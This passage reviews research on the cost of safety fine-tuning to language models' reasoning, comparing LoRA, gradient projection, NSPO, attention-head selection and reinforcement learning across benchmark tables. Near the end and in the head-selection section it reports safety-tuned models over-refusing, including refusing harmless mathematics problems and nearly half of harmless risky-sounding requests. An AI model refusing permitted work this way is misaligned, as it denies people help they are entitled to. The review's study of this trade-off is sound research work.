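In reinforcement learning, the usual restriction is the KL penalty. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested it by training chat models with GRPO, using a guard model's verdicts as the reward. Without the penalty, the models became much safer but lost a lot of general ability. With the penalty at $\beta = 0.1$, they kept most of that ability but gained far less safety. The paper shows these results only in a chart and for one value of $\beta$, so it isn't clear whether the penalty does anything more than weaken the training.

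The penalty limits safety gains partly because trainers calculate it on the training prompts, which here were all safety prompts. As Lee and colleagues' formula shows, a model that often answers such prompts unsafely can't become safe without diverging from its starting point on them. The penalty therefore discourages the change that the training is meant to make, and it limits changes on algebra problems only indirectly. Measuring the divergence on mathematics prompts would target the damage better, but the group didn't try this.

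An older approach is to average the model's weights from before and after alignment, which Lin and colleagues studied in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023). In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues used it as a baseline after SFT on refusals. Averaging raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 57.1 to 64.0, close to the original 67.3. But it lowered the model's score for resisting StrongReject jailbreaks from 97.3 to 77.3. That score was 56.6 before any safety training, so averaging lost about half of the safety gain.

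### LoRA on the same safety data

Mou and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the jailbreak data that had caused large losses when they trained all the weights. The unsafe column again averages their three jailbreak tests.

| Model | Training | Unsafe replies (%) | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 37.0 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| | LoRA SFT | 3.3 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| | LoRA DPO | 20.1 | 70.20 | 71.6 |
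| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 17.9 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| | LoRA SFT | 0.3 | 53.49 | 45.6 |
| | LoRA DPO | 9.8 | 54.40 | 46.2 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 53.5 | 56.81 | 10.0 |
| | LoRA SFT | 2.8 | 53.36 | 12.6 |
| | LoRA DPO | 27.9 | 55.12 | 11.8 |

The Llama SFT runs come closest to a comparison at equal safety. Unsafe replies fell to 0.3% with LoRA and to almost zero with full-weight training, but only full-weight training caused large losses on MMLU and MATH-500. Almost none of that extra loss was necessary for safety. Refusals and badly formatted answers probably caused most of the MMLU loss, so LoRA may help mainly by keeping refusals from spreading to ordinary questions.

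The case for LoRA is weaker with DPO. Qwen's MATH-500 score rose slightly to 71.6 with LoRA, but 20.1% of its replies to jailbreaks were still unsafe, compared with 6.7% after full-weight DPO on the same data. LoRA may therefore preserve reasoning partly because the model learns less. On WildJailbreak alone, LoRA DPO about matched full-weight DPO on mixed data, with attack success rates of 29.40% and 29.95%. The LoRA model solved 12 more MATH-500 problems, which could be chance, and was less safe on the other two jailbreak tests.

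LoRA can also do more harm than full-weight training. Sun and colleagues ran SFT and then DPO on Llama-3.1-8B, both with and without LoRA. The StrongReject score was 99.9 in both cases, but MMLU was 61.2 with LoRA and 69.0 without it, and GPQA was 10.3 with LoRA and 26.9 without it. A GPQA score so far below chance suggests that many answers were missing. The LoRA learning rate was $10^{-4}$, a hundred times the other rate they list, which may explain the damage. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, used the same high rate to train LoRA adapters on only one type of weight matrix, and Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score fell from 87.4 to 20.8.

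### Why a low-rank update might spare reasoning

Mou and colleagues found that LoRA changed the weights more than full-weight training did in most layers, so it doesn't seem to protect reasoning by keeping the weight changes small. LoRA SFT moved the model's internal activations less on ordinary instructions and more on jailbreaks, so its effect was more selective.

They explain this by the directions of the weight changes. A layer with original weights $W_0$ and update $\Delta W$ turns an input $x$ into $W_0x+\Delta Wx$, so the update has no effect on inputs for which $\Delta Wx=0$. They compared each of the eight main input directions of $W_0$ with each of the eight main input directions of $\Delta W$, using a similarity scale where 0 means the two are at right angles. The highest similarity was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full-weight training.

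This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because mathematics problems may use many directions outside the main eight. The low similarity may also be partly due to LoRA's input directions starting out random, since two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.016. Randomness doesn't fully explain the low similarity, though, because adapters trained on code and finance overlapped more with the original directions than the safety adapter did.

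Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, reduced the update to a single direction. Rank-1 LoRA learns two vectors, $a$ and $b$, for each weight matrix and changes the layer's output to

$$Wx+b\,(a^{\top}x)$$

The number $a^{\top}x$ measures how much of direction $a$ the input contains. If it is large for harmful requests and near zero for mathematics, the layer adds $b$ only when a request looks harmful. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, $a$ and $b$ together contain only 8,192 trainable numbers.

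They tested this by using SFT to train three R1-distilled models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal, the dataset of six-word thoughts and refusals from *Safety Tax*. Full-weight training lowered reasoning scores, and in most layers of the 14B model it spread its changes over the equivalent of about 40 to 100 directions. Rank-1 LoRA made the models about as safe as full-weight training did, but kept their scores on AIME, GPQA and two programming tests close to their starting levels, with small drops in a few cases. This is good evidence that training on even very uniform refusals need not damage reasoning.

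In the 14B model, rank 1 gave the best balance on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA. Training only 16 middle layers was often enough. But the comparison used each setting's best checkpoint out of ten, chosen by test score. The results therefore show that rank 1 can be enough, but not that it is better than a slightly higher rank.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also report that LoRA stopped helping when they safety-tuned an ordinary chat model, whereas Mou and colleagues found that it worked well on three. Xue and Mirzasoleiman theorize that extra rank does less harm to abilities that use many independent directions, and they suggest that reasoning uses more of these directions than instruction following does. Their theory doesn't explain why Llama's score on the chat test MT-Bench fell only from 7.43 to 7.31 in Mou's LoRA SFT run. The training data may explain it better, because Mou and colleagues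 trained their models on GPT-4's varied safe replies rather than a stock refusal.

### Removing the harmful part of an update

Gradient projection is a more direct test of whether safety updates conflict with reasoning. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the safety loss and $g_r$ the gradient of the loss on a general task. An ordinary training step changes the weights by $-\eta g_s$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To a first approximation, this changes the general loss by $-\eta\,g_r^{\top}g_s$, which is an increase when the two gradients point in partly opposite directions. Projection subtracts the part of $g_s$ that lies along $g_r$:

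$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{g_r^{\top}g_s}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

The new direction is at right angles to $g_r$, so a small step along it leaves the general loss unchanged. The safety loss still falls, by about $\eta\|\tilde g_s\|^2$, unless nothing remains after the subtraction.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_r=(3,4)$ and $g_s=(1,-2)$. Their product is $3-8=-5$ and $\|g_r\|^2=25$, so

$$\tilde g_s=(1,-2)+0.2\,(3,4)=(1.6,-1.2)$$

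With a learning rate of 0.01, the ordinary step lowers the safety loss by 0.05 and raises the general loss by 0.05. The projected step leaves the general loss unchanged and lowers the safety loss by 0.04, a fifth less than the ordinary step.

Some methods project only when the product is negative. If $g_s$ were $(2,1)$, the product would be 10, and the safety step would also lower the general loss, so there would be no reason to remove the shared part.

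The calculation holds only for small steps, and projection protects only the tasks used to compute $g_r$. Projection also changes the gradient very little when the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. Bhandari and colleagues measured the cosine between helpfulness and harmlessness gradients, and at the largest average they found, projection would reduce the gradient's squared length by less than 0.1%. If safety and reasoning gradients are similarly close to perpendicular, projection can help much only when small conflicts add up over many steps or a few steps conflict strongly.

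### Null-space constrained policy optimization

NSPO, which Niu and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, protects a layer's outputs on general prompts instead of a general loss. They ran 1,000 prompts about common sense, mathematics and code through the original model and collected the inputs $K$ to each weight matrix $W$. An update $\Delta$ leaves the layer's outputs on these prompts unchanged if $\Delta K=0$, because then $(W+\Delta)K=WK$. They therefore restricted each safety gradient to input directions in which $K$ has almost no component. They combined this with GRPO, dropped the KL penalty, and trained on 11,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts.

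For comparison, they ran DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF with its safety labels and separately with its helpfulness labels. The average below covers MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and three harder tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The HarmBench and SorryBench columns give attack success rates.

| Model | Training | HarmBench (%) | SorryBench (%) | MMLU | GSM8K | Six-test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
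| Llama-3-8B | None | 7.5 | 34.2 | 63.8 | 75.4 | 34.8 |
| | DPO, helpfulness | 57.3 | 89.1 | 60.5 | 60.0 | 29.3 |
| | DPO, safety | 5.7 | 14.8 | 57.8 | 62.6 | 29.7 |
| | NSPO | 0.2 | 16.8 | 63.6 | 76.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 13.8 | 41.9 | 71.7 | 81.7 | 53.0 |
| | DPO, helpfulness | 14.7 | 41.2 | 71.7 | 80.2 | 52.2 |
| | DPO, safety | 18.3 | 40.9 | 71.4 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| | NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 71.7 | 82.0 | 53.2 |

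On Llama, NSPO and safety DPO gave similar protection on SorryBench, and NSPO gave more on HarmBench. Safety DPO lowered the GSM8K score by 13 points, while NSPO didn't lower it. Llama could therefore become safer without a noticeable loss in mathematics. The comparison doesn't isolate the projection's effect, because NSPO also replaces DPO with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. The mathematics prompts that NSPO protected also came from GSM8K, although the other scores held up too.

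The chart comparing NSPO with plain GRPO better isolates the projection's effect. Without a KL penalty or a projection, GRPO made the model safe but lowered its general scores. Adding the projection kept the model safe and prevented most of that loss. NSPO also moved the weights further than GRPO, which adds to the evidence that the direction of a weight change matters more than its size.

Some trade-off remains. When the group raised the number of general prompts from 500 to 2,000, the models kept more of their general ability but became less safe, because protecting more directions leaves fewer for learning safety.

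### Safety and helpfulness labels from one dataset

The two DPO baselines allow a direct comparison of safety and helpfulness tuning, which the other studies lack. Both use labels from the same dataset, and the models were tested on reasoning afterwards. On the six-test average, $D$ is about +0.4 points for Llama and +0.3 for Qwen, so safety tuning did no more harm overall than helpfulness tuning. Results varied by test. Llama scored 2.7 points lower on MMLU after safety tuning than after helpfulness tuning, but 2.6 points higher on GSM8K.

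Llama lost about five points on average with either set of labels, which suggests a shared cause, such as the dataset's short answers or the strength of the training. But the helpfulness labels taught Llama to comply with harmful requests, as its HarmBench result shows, so this wasn't ordinary helpfulness tuning. Niu and colleagues also don't report the KL divergence of the two runs or count refusals on the reasoning tests. The Qwen result is even less informative because DPO with safety labels didn't make that model clearly safer.

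### Orthogonal gradient projection

Sun and colleagues applied projection directly to the gradients in SFT and DPO. They estimated two protected directions, one from 200 UltraFeedback examples and one from 200 factual questions, and recalculated them every few steps. The safety data paired 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o mini. SimpleQA, the last column below, tests models on short factual questions.

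| Model | Training | StrongReject | MMLU | GPQA | IFEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 44.8 | 73.5 | 34.2 | 64.3 | 3.3 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 95.5 | 72.1 | 31.0 | 51.9 | 0.5 |
| | With projection | 97.1 | 70.6 | 31.3 | 64.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 56.6 | 71.1 | 22.9 | 67.3 | 1.9 |
| | DPO | 97.7 | 66.2 | 23.6 | 41.2 | 0.3 |
| | DPO with LoRA | 87.4 | 69.6 | 21.7 | 59.0 | 0.6 |
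| | DPO with projection | 85.9 | 71.6 | 23.6 | 63.8 | 3.1 |

The Qwen models were about equally safe on StrongReject with and without projection. Projection restored almost all of the lost instruction following, but GPQA hardly changed and MMLU ended 1.5 points lower. In the Llama DPO runs, projection prevented the MMLU loss, but the model was less safe than after plain DPO. Projection did somewhat better than LoRA at a similar StrongReject score.

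The headline result exaggerates the benefit of projection. Sun and colleagues average the percentage changes in score on ten tests, and for Llama after SFT and DPO, projection raised this average from 19.74% to 32.98%. SimpleQA alone accounts for more than the whole increase. Its score rose only from 0.28 to 3.28 out of 100, but the score before safety training was 1.90, so the percentage change went from −85% to +73%. SimpleQA also resembles the factual questions that the method used as a reference.

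Projection made little difference in mathematics. After SFT, Qwen scored 89.6 on GSM8K without projection and 90.8 with it, a difference of about 16 of the 1,319 problems. After DPO, the gap was smaller. These runs show that projection can protect instruction following and factual answers, but there was little mathematical loss for it to prevent.

### Choosing which attention heads to train

Cai and colleagues asked whether the damage comes from particular parts of the model. An attention head is a small unit that controls which earlier tokens the model draws on, and a transformer has hundreds of them. Before safety training, they scored each head on how strongly the gradients for safety and general knowledge opposed each other, and on how much switching the head off changed general accuracy compared with refusal behavior.

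They then used SFT to train all heads, a random quarter, the quarter with the highest conflict scores, or the quarter with the lowest. Every run used rank-32 LoRA on the heads' query weights and 10,000 WildJailbreak examples, half of them harmless. Safety is the share of jailbreaks the model resisted, averaged over three tests.

| Heads trained | Llama GSM8K | Llama safety (%) | Qwen GSM8K | Qwen safety (%) |
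|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 67.2 | 91.0 | 57.3 |
| All | 20.8 | 90.6 | 24.2 | 88.7 |
| Random quarter | 75.7 | 94.4 | 71.4 | 78.6 |
| Highest conflict | 68.8 | 91.8 | 36.2 | 77.3 |
| Lowest conflict | 77.2 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 81.5 |
| All, with projection | 71.0 | 89.8 | 88.2 | 77.0 |

All the trained Llama models were about equally safe, so the differences in their GSM8K scores don't come from learning less about safety. Most of the benefit came from training fewer heads, since training a random quarter did nearly as well as training the lowest-conflict quarter. The choice of heads mattered much more for Qwen, where training the lowest-conflict heads produced a safer model than training the highest-conflict ones, with a GSM8K score 48 points higher. For Mistral-7B, the choice made no difference on GSM8K.

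The Llama runs also give the strongest result for projection at equal safety. When the group trained all heads, projecting away conflicts with MMLU questions raised the GSM8K score from 20.8 to 71.0, while safety fell by less than one point. But projection doesn't reliably help. When the group trained a random quarter of Qwen's heads, projection lowered the GSM8K score from 71.4 to 36.2.

These large losses may not reflect lost mathematical skill. When Cai and colleagues trained all heads, Qwen's GSM8K score fell by 67 points, but its MMLU score fell by less than one point. In sample replies, the trained models sometimes skipped the working or refused harmless problems. The group doesn't count these failures, so the conflict scores may identify heads that affect whether a model writes out its reasoning.

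### Whether safety has directions of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions in the weights that were specific to safety, which developers could train while leaving the rest alone. They found none in five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They first identified the main directions in which alignment or safety tuning had changed the weights. Then they fine-tuned the models on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of each new update that lay in those directions. Compared with a random part of the same size, this part improved mathematics more after the mathematics training and increased harmfulness more after the training on harmful answers.

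They also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlapped. In safety-tuned models, the safety update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful update. The results were similar when they used only DPO for safety tuning.

This does not necessarily contradict Mou and colleagues' claim that LoRA puts safety in nearly separate directions, because the two groups made different comparisons. Mou and colleagues compared a safety update with the original weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues compared it with the change from mathematics training. An update could avoid the main directions of the original weights and still overlap with the change from later mathematics training. Some of the overlap may also arise because Ponkshe and colleagues started safety tuning from base models, which had to learn to answer questions at the same time.

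Projection can work even if safety has no directions of its own, as long as some change makes the model safer without disturbing the protected tasks. But the overlap may explain why the NSPO models became less safe when the group protected more general prompts.

### Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning restricts the update in another way, because it adjusts only answers the model already produces. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared SFT on STAR-1 with reinforcement learning on the same 1,000 prompts, in which a reward model scored the answers. It measured safety with AttaQ, which scores replies to adversarial questions from 0 to 1, and AIR-Bench, which measures the share of risky requests the model refuses.

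| Model | Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 92.0 | 46.3 |
| | SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 91.8 | 46.9 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 92.3 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 96.4 | 74.2 |
| | SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 95.5 | 74.7 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 96.4 | 75.2 |

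Both models were safer after reinforcement learning than after SFT, and their reasoning scores were equal or better, except for Qwen3-8B on GPQA. Weaker safety training therefore can't explain the reasoning advantage of reinforcement learning. But SFT on this dataset had lowered scores on these tests by at most 1.7 points, so there was little loss to avoid. The reward model was also general-purpose, so it could have rewarded good answers as well as safe ones, and the group didn't test over-refusal.

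Jia and colleagues also measured how uncertain the 7B model was about its next token when it wrote words such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often come before a change of approach. On AIME problems, average uncertainty was 3.12 before training, 2.73 after SFT and 3.00 after reinforcement learning. They argue that SFT makes a model explore fewer solutions. The direction of the AIME scores fits this argument, but SFT didn't lower the model's score, so the reduced uncertainty did no measurable harm there.

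In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined reinforcement learning with several other protections. They began with SFT on 100 harmful prompts, then rewarded safe reasoning and safe, useful answers, and mixed in mathematics, programming and general reasoning problems. They also projected the safety gradient whenever it conflicted with the reasoning gradient. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on five general tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8.

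Removing one component at a time shows how much projection and mixed data each contributed.

| Training | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.6 | 98.4 | 93.1 | 33.7 |
| Without projection | 98.9 | 97.2 | 90.6 | 32.5 |
| Without mixed data | 98.3 | 99.2 | 90.6 | 30.1 |

All three versions were about equally safe on these two tests. Projection added about 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 1.2 on LiveCodeBench, a modest benefit that could partly be chance. The final LiveCodeBench score was still six points below the model's 39.8 before training, although Sun, Liu and colleagues write that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax. In the largest test, on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

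The 7B model also continued to over-refuse. The original model refused 4.7% of risky-sounding but harmless requests. After training, it refused 47.7%, which fell to 22.3% when the group added harmless prompts to the training. Projecting away conflicts with mathematics and programming doesn't teach a model which risky-sounding requests are safe to answer.
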